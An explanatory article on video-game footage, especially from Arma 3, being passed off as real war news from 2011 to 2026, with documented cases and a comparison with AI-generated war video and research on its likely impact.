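# Video game footage passed off as war news, and what it predicts about AI-generated war video

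## What game footage and AI-generated war video are

Game footage is video recorded inside a video game or simulator. For more than a decade, people have posted footage from military games as film of real fighting, with captions about Afghanistan, Syria, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. More recently, people have also posted AI-generated video as real. A model creates this video from a text prompt or an image.

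Game footage and AI-generated video both appeared in the first days of the US-Israeli war with Iran in 2026. On 28 February, an X account shared a clip of two jets bombing a city and dodging anti-aircraft fire, which a Chinese-language account had presented as the American attack. According to PC Gamer's *Once again, Arma 3 gameplay is being passed around as real combat*, the jets came from the military simulator Arma 3. A South Korean YouTube channel had posted a virtually identical video in December 2024, clearly labelled as a game. On 3 March, another X account posted a clip of Tel Aviv under attack with the Arabic caption "Israel is burning now". In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, Malashenko (2026) traced it to linked Facebook and Instagram accounts that had posted it a day earlier. Their caption read like a prompt for a video generator and ended with a notice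 that the clip had been made with AI for entertainment.

Fact-checkers, broadcasters and platforms had years of practice with game clips before convincing AI video arrived. Can they use that experience to predict what the newer fakes will be like, or has AI generation changed the problem?

Most of the evidence comes from two wars. Israel and Iran fought the first, often called the 12-day war, from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. *The first AI war*, by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes AI-generated scenes of a destroyed Tel Aviv appearing soon after Iran's first missiles. VERA Files' *Israel-Iran ‘war footage’ came from a video game, NOT real* (2025) found a clip from the game Arma 3 on Filipino Facebook accounts from 15 June. By late July, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) were warning in *Iran-Israel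 AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that AI deception was advancing faster than analysts' ability to detect it.

The second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck nuclear facilities, military infrastructure and leadership targets in Iran. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* gives the campaign's official name as Operation Epic Fury. Iran answered with drones and missiles against Israel, several Gulf states and American forces in the region. In mid-June, *Behind gunfire and bloodshed, how is the Middle East situation being turned* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited reports of a US-Iranian agreement to end the fighting but noted that there had not yet been substantial progress.

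### How a game engine makes a scene

A game engine is the software that runs a game's world. It stores every tank, tree and building as a 3D model, a surface built from thousands of small triangles with pictures wrapped around them for colour and texture. Many times a second, a physics simulation updates the positions of moving objects. For a falling bomb, it adds a little downward speed for gravity, moves the bomb by its speed multiplied by the time since the last update, and checks whether the bomb has hit anything. If it has, the engine triggers an explosion.

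The engine then calculates what a virtual camera would see. A point at distance *z* ahead of the camera and *x* to the side of its line of sight appears on the screen at a position proportional to *x*/*z*, so a jet twice as far away looks half as big. The engine adds light and shadow to finish the frame, then starts on the next. Thirty to sixty frames a second look like continuous motion. The player can often put the camera where a bystander with a phone would stand and record the screen for as long as the battle lasts.

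Because the game stores one scene, a building keeps its shape when the camera turns away and back, and a wall falls after the shell hits. Simulating smoke and fire fully would take too much computing, so games usually build them from many small translucent pictures called particles.

### Why the game is so often Arma 3

Arma 3, released by the Czech studio Bohemia Interactive in 2013, appears in these cases more often than any other simulator, though others such as War Thunder and Digital Combat Simulator also turn up. Arma 3's page on Steam, the online shop for PC games, advertises a "massive military sandbox" with over 20 vehicles and 40 weapons. "Sandbox" means that players can set up their own battles instead of following a fixed story.

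Arma 3 on its own would be of limited use to a faker, since it depicts a fictional conflict in 2035. But player-made mods can add new terrain, aircraft, vehicles, weapons, uniforms and whole scenarios, as mxdwn reported. More than 20,000 mods were available when Bohemia published a statement about the misuse of its game in November 2022, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Arma 3 studio says game footage is being used to spread fake*. PC Gamer's *Bohemia Interactive wants people to please stop using Arma 3 to create* found that Steam's mod library had many free Ukrainian and Russian models and scenarios depicting the war between the two countries.

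Players also film what they build. Pavel Křižka, Bohemia's head of public relations, said in GamesIndustry.biz's *Bohemia’s war against Arma 3’s misinformation misuse* that most clips start with YouTube users who want views and have no interest in propaganda. They choose a title that suggests real combat, then name the game deep in the description or at the end of the video, where few people look. Křižka guessed that hundreds or thousands of such videos were online. Someone who wants to deceive people can reuse one of these videos instead of making their own.

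Křižka said Bohemia would not remove a legal mod just because someone had used it in a propaganda video, and that Arma 4 would also be open to modding. In 2025 Evan Vischi, the series' marketing manager, described the misuse as a downside that comes with giving players so much freedom (VideoGamer, *ARMA devs says real-world misinformation is ‘the cost’ of making realistic games*).

### How a video model makes a clip

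A video model generates footage without a stored scene. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn from a very large collection of videos paired with descriptions. During training, software adds random noise to a video, from a trace to enough to erase the picture completely, and a neural network learns to estimate the added noise. To make a new clip, the software starts with pure noise in the dimensions of a whole clip. The network estimates the noise, guided by the user's prompt, and the software subtracts part of it. These steps repeat many times until a moving picture emerges. For speed, most models work on a compressed version of the video, then expand it into full frames.

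The network works on many frames together, which keeps a street looking like the same street from one moment to the next but also makes long clips take a lot of computing power. In March 2026, when PolitiFact advised readers on spotting fakes, some generators, including Google's Veo, could produce at most eight seconds of video at a time, though anyone can join several clips in an editing program.

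Whatever looks like physics in an AI-generated video comes from patterns in the training videos. The software never calculates a missile's path or tests whether two objects have touched.

In March 2026, BBC Verify named four popular tools for making AI video: Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese app Seedance, and Grok, which is built into X. Two detection tools attributed the Tel Aviv clip to Sora. People were still using Google's tools to make war fakes late in the year. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) reports that a clip of supposed damage to the bridge circulated on 17 November and that a detector identified Google AI as its source.

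### Where the two kinds differ

**Skill and time.** Staging a new battle in Arma 3 takes a capable computer, the right mods and some practice. Krzysztof Bielawski, the Arma project lead, told VideoGamer that people who make such fakes often have to add fog and blur before the result resembles phone footage. With a video model, the whole job takes minutes. Timothy Graham of the Queensland University of Technology told BBC Verify that "the barrier to creating convincing synthetic conflict footage has essentially collapsed". He is right about making footage, but copying somebody else's Arma video and writing a false caption was already quick and free. AI therefore saves the most work for a person who wants a scene that does not yet exist.

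**What a clip can depict.** A game can show only what someone has modelled, which in Arma 3 is mostly military hardware. The jets in the 28 February clip flew over an unnamed city, and only the caption identified the country. AI video tools can depict a specific place named in a prompt. BBC Verify tracked one AI fake that showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames, with a crowd running towards it, at a time when Iranian drones and missiles really were threatening the city. To make the same scene in Arma 3, a player would need models of the tower and the streets around it, as well as a convincing crowd. Bohemia, the game's developer, lists natural human movement among the things games do badly. AI tools can also fake other kinds of evidence, such as a satellite photograph BBC Verify found that purported to show damage to a US naval base in Bahrain.

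**Visual errors.** Game footage tends to have errors in how things look. Bohemia's advice, reprinted by PC Gamer, mentions smoke that separates into odd little clouds, as one would expect of particle effects, ammunition counters left on the screen, and equipment that doesn't belong in the conflict. AI-generated video looks more detailed but gets cause and effect wrong. Malashenko noticed parked cars that were already crumpled, though nothing seemed to have hit them. In another supposed strike on Tel Aviv, DW pointed out, rooftop antennas collapse before the missile arrives, and a building topples onto a neighbour that stays intact. A shaky camera is common to both kinds of video. People who pass off game footage get the effect by filming a monitor with an unsteady hand, while the caption of the Tel Aviv clip specified a camera that "shakes slightly".

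A game clip often has **a public original**, an older upload that is longer or sharper than the copy, with the game's name somewhere on the page. An AI-generated clip may have no earlier version if the person who made it is also the one passing it off. The Tel Aviv clip did have one, which was posted with a disclosure, and someone else then reposted the video without the disclosure. The Arma video had lost its label in the same way.

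AI-generated video is, in principle, easier to trace to its source than game footage, because some AI companies mark what their tools produce. A recording of a game is an ordinary video file, and it may contain nothing that identifies the game unless part of the game's interface is visible. Google hides a signal called SynthID in its tools' output, and PolitiFact found fake pictures of captured American soldiers that still had the visible Gemini logo in one corner. But such a logo is easy to crop out, and other generators may add no mark.

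### Cheap fakes, old footage and false captions

*About That Pelosi Video* (Chesney, Citron and Jurecic, 2019), published on 29 May of that year, describes deceptive videos that need no AI as frauds "now sometimes called cheapfakes or shallowfakes". It was prompted by a recording of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, that someone had slowed down so that she sounded drunk. Two weeks later, the media scholars Joan Donovan and Britt Paris called the same video a cheapfake in *Slate*. Their definition, quoted in MIT's *Slowing down footage*, includes "restaging or recontextualizing existing footage".

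Paris and Donovan's full report, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, followed in September. It defined a cheap fake as an audiovisual manipulation made with cheap, accessible software or no software at all. Data & Society, the research institute that published the report, credits them with coining the term, though the May article shows that it was already in use.

The words "or with none" matter for game footage because they include video that nobody has altered. In *ACM Multimedia Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes*, Aneja, Midoglu and colleagues (2022) state that a genuine picture shared with a misleading claim counts as a cheapfake. They consider such cases much harder to detect than tampered media, since the file holds no trace of editing. They cite an experiment in which people judged whether news photographs matched their captions, without using a search engine, and were right only about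 65% of the time.

Definitions of "cheap fake" differ. Swann (2024), writing for PolitiFact during that year's US election campaign, described cheap fakes as real videos that someone has edited with simple tools or taken out of context. Donald Trump's campaign was then trying to redefine the term as unedited video of Joe Biden's decline that the White House wanted to hide. An Arma clip fits awkwardly under "real videos" because it is an authentic recording, but of a game. It fits easily under the broader 2019 definition, which counts any misleading media made without AI, whether the falsehood is in the edit or only in the caption.

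The categories can no longer be distinguished by how hard the video is to make. In 2019, *Deepfakes and cheap fakes* described AI manipulation as the method that required the most computing and was least accessible to the public. By 2026, a user could generate a video by typing a sentence and waiting a few minutes.

Game footage belongs to the same category as recycled footage, which is real video from another time or place presented as the current event. On 1 March 2026 an X user posted a video of a huge explosion and claimed it showed Tel Aviv under Iranian attack. PolitiFact's *These videos don’t show US strikes in Iran* identified it as the 2015 chemical warehouse disaster in Tianjin, China. Brookings counts game clips as a form of recycling, and writing a false caption takes much the same work for either kind. But unlike the Tianjin explosion, a battle in the game Arma never happened,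 and in that respect game footage is closer to AI-generated video. People who post war fakes also mix the kinds. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (October 2026) examined a single video that combined real scenes from Lebanon and Gaza with fake ones.

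## Game clips passed off as war footage, 2011 to 2026

### Television and a defence ministry, 2011 to 2018

On 26 September 2011, the British channel ITV1 broadcast *Exposure: Gaddafi and the IRA*, a documentary about the Libyan leader's support for the Irish Republican Army. One sequence, in which men on the ground hit a helicopter with heavy machine-gun fire, came from the video game Arma 2, the predecessor to Arma 3 (2013). The on-screen label read "IRA Film 1988", and the narrator called the sequence the terrorists' own footage.

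The IRA did attack a British Army helicopter in June 1988, and filmed the attack. Ofcom (2012), the British broadcasting regulator, explained in its ruling how the game clip replaced the real film. The director had watched the genuine footage in a 1989 episode of the investigative series *The Cook Report*, and production staff looked for a longer and better copy. About eight weeks later he saw a clip online and took it for the full version. The uploader had described it as a Provisional IRA unit shooting down a helicopter near Silverbridge on 23 June 1988. A member of ITV's compliance team had doubts about the sound effects and the pictures, and asked whether the clip showed the attack. The producer said it did. Neither the producer nor the director compared the clip with the *Cook Report* film, which they blamed on their deadline. The online video later carried a notice calling it a recreation,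 but ITV's staff insisted that the notice had not been there when they first watched it.

Twenty-six viewers alerted Ofcom to the helicopter scene and to a second mistake in the same programme, footage of a Belfast riot that was several years older than the narrator said. ITV apologised, took the documentary off its catch-up service, and began requiring producers of current affairs programmes to list the date and source of all archive film. On 23 January 2012, four months after the broadcast, Ofcom ruled that ITV had materially misled its audience. Ofcom accepted that the harm was arguably limited, since the attack had happened and people had known about it for years. But the clip differed so much from the real film that Ofcom was "very surprised" anyone had believed it.

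On 14 November 2017, the Russian defence ministry posted images, one of them from a mobile phone game, as "irrefutable evidence" that American forces were working with Islamic State. The posts appeared on Twitter and Facebook in Russian, Arabic and English. The ministry said the game image showed an Islamic State convoy leaving Abu Kamal, near the Syrian-Iraqi border, five days earlier. Bellingcat's *The Russian Ministry of Defence Publishes Screenshots of Computer Games as Evidence* (2017) matched it to a promotional video for the game, AC-130 Gunship Simulator. The image was a cropped frame in which part of the developer's "development footage" notice was still legible. The other images came from videos filmed in Iraq in 2016.

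Twitter users recognised the game almost at once, and the ministry deleted its posts within hours, according to The Washington Times (2017). The Moscow Times' *Russian State TV Also Ran Video Game 'Evidence'* reports that state television had already broadcast the images that afternoon. The ministry said it was looking into the role of a civilian employee, Gizmodo (2017) reported. The accusation kept circulating after the posts were deleted. In February 2018, after an American bombardment killed a group of Russian mercenaries, the widow of one of them showed reporters a video that another war widow had sent her. She said it proved the Americans were collaborating with Islamic militants. RFE/RL's *Virtual Syria?* identifies it as footage from the same gunship game.

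On 25 February 2018, Channel One, Russia's largest state broadcaster, showed about a second of the video game Arma 3 in a tribute to the armed forces. The clip showed a burning vehicle through a gun sight. Reports disagree about whom that part of the tribute honoured. BBC's *Russian TV airs video game as Syria war footage* and RFE/RL name Roman Filippov, a pilot who had died in Syria that month, while Meduza's *Russian state TV broadcasts a computer game video as footage* (2018) names Alexander Prokhorenko, a soldier who died there in 2016. Users of Pikabu, a Russian site similar to Reddit, recognised the game, and some wondered whether an unhappy editor had planted the clip as a cry for help.

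Channel One said an editor had taken the shot from its archive, where it had ended up after an earlier story about computer games. iMediaEthics' *Russian TV News Channel 1 uses computer game footage in news report* records that the channel gave the site the same explanation. If that is right, nobody outside the broadcaster deceived it, and the clip lost its label in Channel One's own archive. Reports written at the time all date the broadcast to February 2018, though PC Gamer later dated it to September.

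### The Panjshir valley, 2021

On 6 September 2021, the Taliban said they had captured Panjshir, an Afghan province where resistance forces had been holding out. Indian media were already reporting that Pakistan had helped the Taliban. Hasti TV, which describes itself as an Afghan channel in the United Kingdom, posted a clip from the video game Arma 3 as footage of a Pakistani military plane over Panjshir. According to ThePrint, Hasti TV added that official sources had not yet confirmed the video. Republic TV, an Indian news channel, aired it as an exclusive without that caution, and Times Now Navbharat and Zee Hindustan also ran it.

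Alt News (2021), an Indian fact-checking site, found that Faran Jeffery, who describes himself as a counter-terrorism expert, had tweeted the clip with a deadpan caption about the Pakistani air force attacking rebels. He immediately tweeted again to explain that the video came from a game and that he wanted to see who would share it "with a straight face". Alt News concluded that many channels had fallen for the first tweet. According to Neowin, Indian outlets showed the footage for several hours before anyone debunked it. Republic then removed the broadcast from its social media accounts, and Times Now Navbharat also took its broadcast down.

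TV9 Bharatvarsh, a Hindi news channel, used a different Arma clip on the same day. Badiruddin (2021), in *TV9 Bharatvarsh Airs Debunked ARMA-3 Clip As Pak Attack In Panjshir*, quotes a senior editor at the channel introducing the clip as the first evidence that Pakistan was taking part in the battle. The channel repeated the footage for about five minutes and used it again in a prime-time debate. It had shown the same footage on 9 October 2020 as fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and the fact-checking site BOOM had debunked it then. The original had been on YouTube since August 2020, with a title naming the A-10, an American attack plane, and C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down rockets and shells.

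### Ukraine, 2022

Fake footage of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was online at least a week before the invasion began. On 17 February 2022, Reuters reported on a 36-minute video titled "Russia attack on Ukraine", which showed Arma 3 footage under a breaking-news banner. The video had 15,000 views, according to Inven Global. The next day, another account posted ten minutes of footage of jets and air-defence guns, which the Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) traced to a military simulation. Versions of it displayed "BREAKING NEWS" and "LIVE" beside the Russian and Ukrainian flags.

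On 24 February, the day of the invasion, game footage was passed off as war footage on Facebook Gaming, Meta's service for watching people play games. Bloomberg's *Russia-Themed Misinformation Spreads via Facebook, Telegram* counted more than 90 Arma 3 videos with titles about Ukraine, some of them live for up to eight hours. At one point that day, such videos held the top five places on the service. The most popular, a recording of a plane shelling a shoreline, had 52,000 live viewers. The channel's owner, using the name Naruto, kept asking them to subscribe. Another creator told viewers that a reporter was documenting the scene from Ukraine's borders.

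Facebook users shared the videos more than 25,000 times, and Meta removed them after Bloomberg asked the company for comment. Bloomberg's best-known figure, 110,000 viewers, is the number of people watching at the same time. Inven Global and PC Gamer repeated it as the number of people who had seen the videos, but the streams ran for hours, so the full audience was probably much larger.

Four days later, a Facebook page called B.Jr Gaming ran its own stream, looping Arma 3 clips under a breaking-news ticker for three and a half hours. Several of the clips came from a YouTube channel called Compared Comparison, which had labelled its videos as made with a game engine. When VERA Files checked the post, it had 3.4 million views and 13,000 shares. Ordinary Facebook posts carried game clips too. Putterman (2022), in *These video clips do not show Russia’s attack on Ukraine*, traced a clip of a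 jet, captioned "OMG Russia just attacked Ukraine", to Arma 3, and a missile barrage to a War Thunder teaser that had been circulating since December.

The most famous clip of that week was a dogfight made in Digital Combat Simulator, a flight simulator. A YouTube user called Comrade_Corb uploaded it on 24 February in honour of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a Ukrainian fighter ace who existed only in rumour. The uploader named the game in the description and acknowledged that the pilot might be "fake". A day later, a Twitter user posted the video as the Ghost's MiG-29 shooting down a Russian Su-35, according to Snopes' *Is This ‘Ghost of Kyiv’ Video Real?* (2022). JOE's *The urban myth of the ‘Ghost of Kyiv’ has gathered pace* (2022) reported that NEXTA, a news outlet with a large Twitter following, also presented it as real. LADbible reported that Eagle Dynamics, the simulator's developer, had confirmed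 to Reuters that the clips came from its game. PolitiFact pointed out that the uploader had never hidden this.

Television stations were still making the mistake ITV had made in 2011. On the night of 26 February, the Romanian news channel Antena 3 twice showed an Arma 3 clip of an anti-aircraft system firing at a fighter plane, while people in the studio discussed it as a scene from Ukraine. No one from the channel responded for three days. Radu Tudor, a journalist who had been in the studio, then said, without apologising, that errors happen under pressure and that this one had lasted a minute out of 24 hours of live television. CEETV's *CNA warns broadcasters against using unverified content* (2022) reports that Romania's broadcasting council threatened to withdraw the licences of stations that failed to verify their sources.

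On 18 October 2022, a presenter on the pro-Kremlin Georgian channel Sezoni TV showed what he said was the destruction of a Ukrainian tank division, just after a guest had described heavy Ukrainian losses. Myth Detector (2022), a Georgian fact-checking site, found the original on a YouTube channel that labels all its videos as Arma 3. In that version, the burning tanks are Russian and the Ukrainians are firing. A day earlier, a Twitter user had posted other Arma 3 footage, claiming it showed Ukrainian forces hunting Russian tanks with American Javelin missiles. EBU's *Viral 'Javelin Strike' video on Russian tanks* debunked that claim.

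### Israel and Hamas, 2023

On 3 October 2023, the YouTube channel Kazinka Warrior posted a short clip of missiles bringing down two helicopters over countryside. The channel included the word "Arma" in the title and stated in the description that the video was only a simulation. Hamas attacked Israel four days later, and by the end of that day X users were sharing the clip as Hamas shooting down Israeli helicopters. One of the first to share it, a man in India who called himself a journalist, added hashtags in support of Israel and drew 214,000 views. On 8 October an account with 273,000 followers posted the clip with the words "Israeli helicopters getting smashed". That post had 10.6 million views when TheCable published its *FACT CHECK* (2023), the highest view count for a single post in any of these fact-checks.

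Czopek (2023), in *Video clip of aircraft shot down is from video game*, found that the story changed when the clip reached Facebook, with four fighter jets replacing the two helicopters. Some commenters there had already identified the clip as a game. The Birdwatch Archive (2023), which preserves notes from X's correction system, holds one from 01:50 UTC on 8 October that names Arma 3 and links to a fact-check of a helicopter clip. So a correct answer was available on X within a day of Hamas's attack, but millions of people still watched the false version.

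A different helicopter clip appeared on Facebook on 8 October. When someone commented "Nice video game", the account that posted it replied "Not a video game". PolitiFact's *Viral clip shows video game footage, not violence in Israel* pointed out that the words "Belal the Gamer" were visible at the bottom of the picture. VERA Files (2023) traced one clip shared by other pages to Compared Comparison, the channel behind much of the Ukraine stream of February 2022. A second came from a YouTube video whose title had announced a Ukrainian missile strike on a Russian headquarters near Moscow.

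### India and Pakistan, 2025

India began Operation Sindoor, a set of strikes on Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, in the early hours of 7 May 2025. The same day, Indian accounts on X posted a clip of a C-RAM gun hitting jets and said it showed Indian forces shooting down Pakistani planes. One user called the plane an "F17", while another called it a JF-17, a fighter Pakistan flies. Alt News (2025) recorded over three million views for the JF-17 post and over a million for a third post. It found the clip on an Instagram page that had posted it on 30 March, when the owner still described the page as a gamer's. TweakTown's *Viral footage of downed fighter jet turns out to be gameplay* covered what appears to be the same JF-17 post when it had reached 3.4 million viewers. By then, commenters and a Community Note on X had identified the footage as Arma 3.

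Pakistan's supporters used Arma 3 to make the opposite claim. One clip from the game carried text saying that Pakistan had shot down an Indian Rafale, a French-made fighter, near the city of Bahawalpur, according to Full Fact's *Clip of fighter jet being shot down is from video game*. EBU's *Gaza strikes and video game clips falsely shared as 'Operation Sindoor'* (2025) found that people had also passed off older footage as the operation, including Israeli air strikes on Gaza from 2023 and a plane that had crashed in training in April.

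On 8 May, the Pakistani government's official X account joined in with a video praising the armed forces, in which the information minister, Attaullah Tarar, spoke over pictures of pilots, jets and news articles. Semafor's *Why a decade-old video game still fuels social media hoaxes* (2025) reported that the opening shot, an anti-aircraft gun firing at a jet, came from Arma 3. X users recognised it and mocked the government. The information ministry, which also runs an official fact-checking account, replied that the clip was only "for reference". It then changed the subject to international press reports that Pakistan had shot down Rafales.

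That reply had some merit. The Washington Examiner's *Pakistan X account posts video game footage* says that the United States confirmed the loss of Indian Rafales. If so, the Pakistani government used game footage to illustrate a real event, much as ITV had done with the IRA's helicopter attack. Unlike the Pakistani government, ITV admitted its mistake and changed its procedures.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

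Game clips turned up again five weeks later, when Israel attacked Iran. Arma 3 footage appeared on Filipino Facebook accounts, and AAP FactCheck's *Video game footage passed off as Iran-Israel conflict* described other clips. AAP, an Australian news agency, noted that people had already used the same game to fake scenes from Ukraine, Gaza and the India-Pakistan fighting.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the next war, the clip of two jets bombing a city reached English-speaking users through TheUnHeard_One, a self-described MAGA account on X. Its owner wrote admiringly, "It doesn't even look real!" The clip spread beyond anonymous accounts when it was shared by Ben Mulroney, a Canadian radio host who was also presenting the national political programme *The West Block*. PressProgress, a Canadian media watchdog, reported his post and traced the video to the South Korean gaming channel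 where it first appeared.

X showed Community Notes on both the original Chinese-language post and TheUnHeard_One's. Both notes correctly identified the attack as video game footage, but they named War Thunder when the game was Arma 3, as PC Gamer pointed out. The mistake matters mainly to anyone trying to check the note, because a search through War Thunder videos would not turn up the original. The notes also linked to a 2025 PC Gamer article about clips from both games circulating as scenes from the previous Iran war. TheUnHeard_One's owner replied that they "just liked the video" and complained that an opinion was being fact-checked.

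The South Korean channel was called Battle Dragon. In May 2025, The Quint's *ARMA-3 Video Simulation Clip Viral as Pakistan Shooting Down Indian Aircraft* had traced a clip to a channel called BattleDragons, which had labelled it an Arma 3 simulation. If these are the same channel, as their names suggest, people passed off its labelled videos as footage of two wars within a year.

### Smaller cases

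The clips in the table spread less widely or are less well documented. One of them, a four-minute battle between tanks and anti-tank troops, had been on YouTube for almost a year with "ARMA 3" in its title when a Facebook user posted it with the same description but without the game's name (O'Rourke, 2023, *Digitized images are from a video game*).

| Date | Game | Where people shared it, and as what | What the check found | Checked or reported by |
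|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Arma 3 | Online, as Israel's air defences in action | Observers quickly identified the game | PC Gamer |
| Feb 2022 | Arma 3 | TikTok, as Ukraine shooting down a Russian jet | The plane is an American A-10; the original dates from December 2020 | VERA Files |
| May 2022 | A military simulator | Twitter, as Russian missiles destroying NATO jets and helicopters sent to Ukraine | NATO had sent no jets | Snopes |
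| Apr 2023 | Arma 3 | Facebook, as a tank battle in Ukraine | The original dates from April 2022 | O'Rourke |
| May 2025 | Unidentified | X, as India shooting down Pakistani jets; one post had about 670,000 views | A page called Coffin Gaming had posted it on 19 April | Alt News |
| May 2025 | Arma 3 | Social media, as Pakistan shooting down an Indian plane | The original shows a simulated Su-57, a Russian fighter | The Quint |

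These cases are only a sample. By October 2023, Czopek had listed at least seven earlier checks by PolitiFact alone of game clips shared as fighting in Ukraine. Fact-checkers also tend to pick clips that are already popular, and fakes that nobody recognised would not appear in any list. The audience figures are hard to compare because some count simultaneous viewers and others count every time a post appeared on a screen. The record is therefore good evidence of what these fakes look like and who shares them, but not of whether they became more common between 2011 and 2026.

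### What the clips have in common

Most of the clips show aircraft, usually with a gun or a missile battery firing up at them. The main exceptions are the tank battles from Ukraine. Both kinds of scene suit the games, which depict machines better than people. Many of the clips are set at night. Bohemia, Arma's developer, told PC Gamer that fakers like darkness because it hides how little detail the scene contains. The caption almost always announces an enemy loss, so either side in a war can use the same scene by changing a few words, as Indian and Pakistani accounts both did in May 2025.

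People also pass off game clips as war footage when the details make no sense. Bohemia's example is a C-RAM shooting down an A-10, which would mean an American gun destroying an American plane. People have presented such clips as fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan, a Pakistani attack on Panjshir and Ukraine's defence against Russia.

People often reuse the same clips or sources from one war to the next. The best-supported example of one recording being used for two wars is the clip that TV9 Bharatvarsh showed in 2020 and again in 2021. The Washington Examiner noted a possible second example, saying the Pakistani government's clip may be identical to one that Romanian television showed in 2022. More often, people take different videos from the same YouTube channels, as they did with Compared Comparison. These channels already have videos of generic battles when a war starts, which helps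 explain why the fakes appear so early. Pavel Křižka, Bohemia's spokesman, told Semafor that new ones appear at the start of every major conflict.

Someone usually recognised the game quickly, often an ordinary viewer or player. The response then depended on who had shared the clip. ITV, which had to answer to a regulator, gave the fullest account of its error and the only detailed change of procedure in these cases. The Russian defence ministry deleted its posts and blamed an employee, and the Pakistani ministry treated the matter as trivial. On social media, false posts often stayed up and kept gaining views after the correction.

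People share game clips for very different reasons, which are rarely clear from the clip itself. Someone who puts a "LIVE" banner on a recording of Arma 3 knows it is false, and often seems to want subscribers more than to help either army. Faran Jeffery was joking. TheUnHeard_One's owner did not seem to care whether the video was real. The Russian ministry's motive is less clear. Bellingcat saw an attempt to fool the world, while the ministry's own account implies a blunder by one employee, and a cropped screenshot is consistent with both. ITV's director believed he had found the IRA's film. The mercenary's widow had even less reason to doubt her video, since she got it from another woman whose husband had died in the war.

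## Three views of what the game clips predict

People who study misinformation disagree about how much difference AI-generated video will make. Some expect little, because crude fakes already deceived millions. Others expect a lot, because AI can show scenes that no game or archive contains. A third group worries most about real footage, which people can now dismiss as AI. Most of these arguments concern AI fakes in general, so applying them to war video takes some inference.

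### Continuity: better fakes add little

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan come closest to making an argument about game clips. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they list video game footage among the cheap fakes that can work "despite their low quality". They argue that such fakes can work because people are easy to convince when they already agree with the message. On that reasoning, someone who liked the caption "Israeli helicopters getting smashed" had little reason to examine the footage.

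Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of fakes changes what people see only if fakes were scarce before, or if people wanted more of them than they could find. They think neither is true. False stories were already easy to make and find, and most go unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while most of it is consumed by a small group of very active users who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. A fake also has no effect until somebody watches it, and AI does not give people more time to watch.

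Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes misinformation easier to produce but no easier to distribute. A person with a perfect fake video and no followers still needs someone with a large account to share it.

On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that Photoshop has let people make convincing false images for decades. If many fakers don't bother to use it, they may not need realism. Simon, Altay and Mercier also expect AI to help honest journalists. Because people see so much more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to benefit misinformation more overall.

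*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds that crude fakes persist because they are "good enough" for people who care mainly about the story a fake supports. Simon and Altay also think the source matters more than the picture. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. Better AI video would do little to improve the reputation of whoever posts it. The game clips that ITV and Republic TV broadcast fit this account, since both channels put their authority behind footage that players could recognise as a game.

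Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, in which cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content during the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

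Those ratios are now old. By October 2026, AI fakes made up nearly a quarter of everything the British fact-checkers at Full Fact examined, according to their *What's the harm?* (2026). A rising share does not by itself contradict the continuity view. Simon and Altay concede in a footnote that a convincing fake now takes minutes to make, so AI fakes should replace some of the cruder kinds. They leave open whether the new fakes will persuade more people or put them off by looking "studio perfect". The view would be hard to defend if AI fakes greatly enlarged the total audience for false footage, or persuaded people who would have rejected an Arma clip with the same caption.

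One view is that fact-checkers will cope with AI-generated war video. Simon and Altay note that investigators can test a suspicious picture of an event by looking for pictures taken from other angles and comparing them with what witnesses say. This works even if nobody finds where the picture came from.

They expect only modest growth in doubt about real footage. Politicians denied inconvenient evidence long before AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite Donald Trump, who in 2017 questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, a recording of his own voice. Whether a denial works depends mainly on how much the audience already trusts the person making it. Simon and Altay think people may respond to AI by becoming choosier and relying more on sources they consider authoritative. Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger, but set it aside as a different problem from the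 one they are studying.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that improvements "depend on structural and institutional changes rather than on curbing AI-generated content". A platform rule that covers only AI video would not cover an Arma clip or a falsely captioned video of an old explosion. Simon, Altay and Mercier support provenance systems as one of several new practices for journalists and other professionals. If they are right about demand, a label would do little to change the mind of a viewer who wants the clip to be true.

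Nearly all of this rests on the premise that people who want false footage can already get it. The researchers acknowledge limits on where they tested that premise. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to close, polarised elections where the parties can reach voters equally well. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, and Simon and Altay excluded autocracies from their study. All three works predate the 2026 war.

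War may create a demand for footage that elections do not. When missiles start falling, even people with no strong loyalty to either side want to see what is happening. Brookings describes a lag before credible information arrives, and false footage circulates in the meantime. If that demand is unmet, more fakes could matter even on Simon, Altay and Mercier's terms. A defender of continuity could reply that game clips and recycled footage were already meeting it. On the first day of the war in October 2023, X users were already passing off an Arma video as a Hamas attack.

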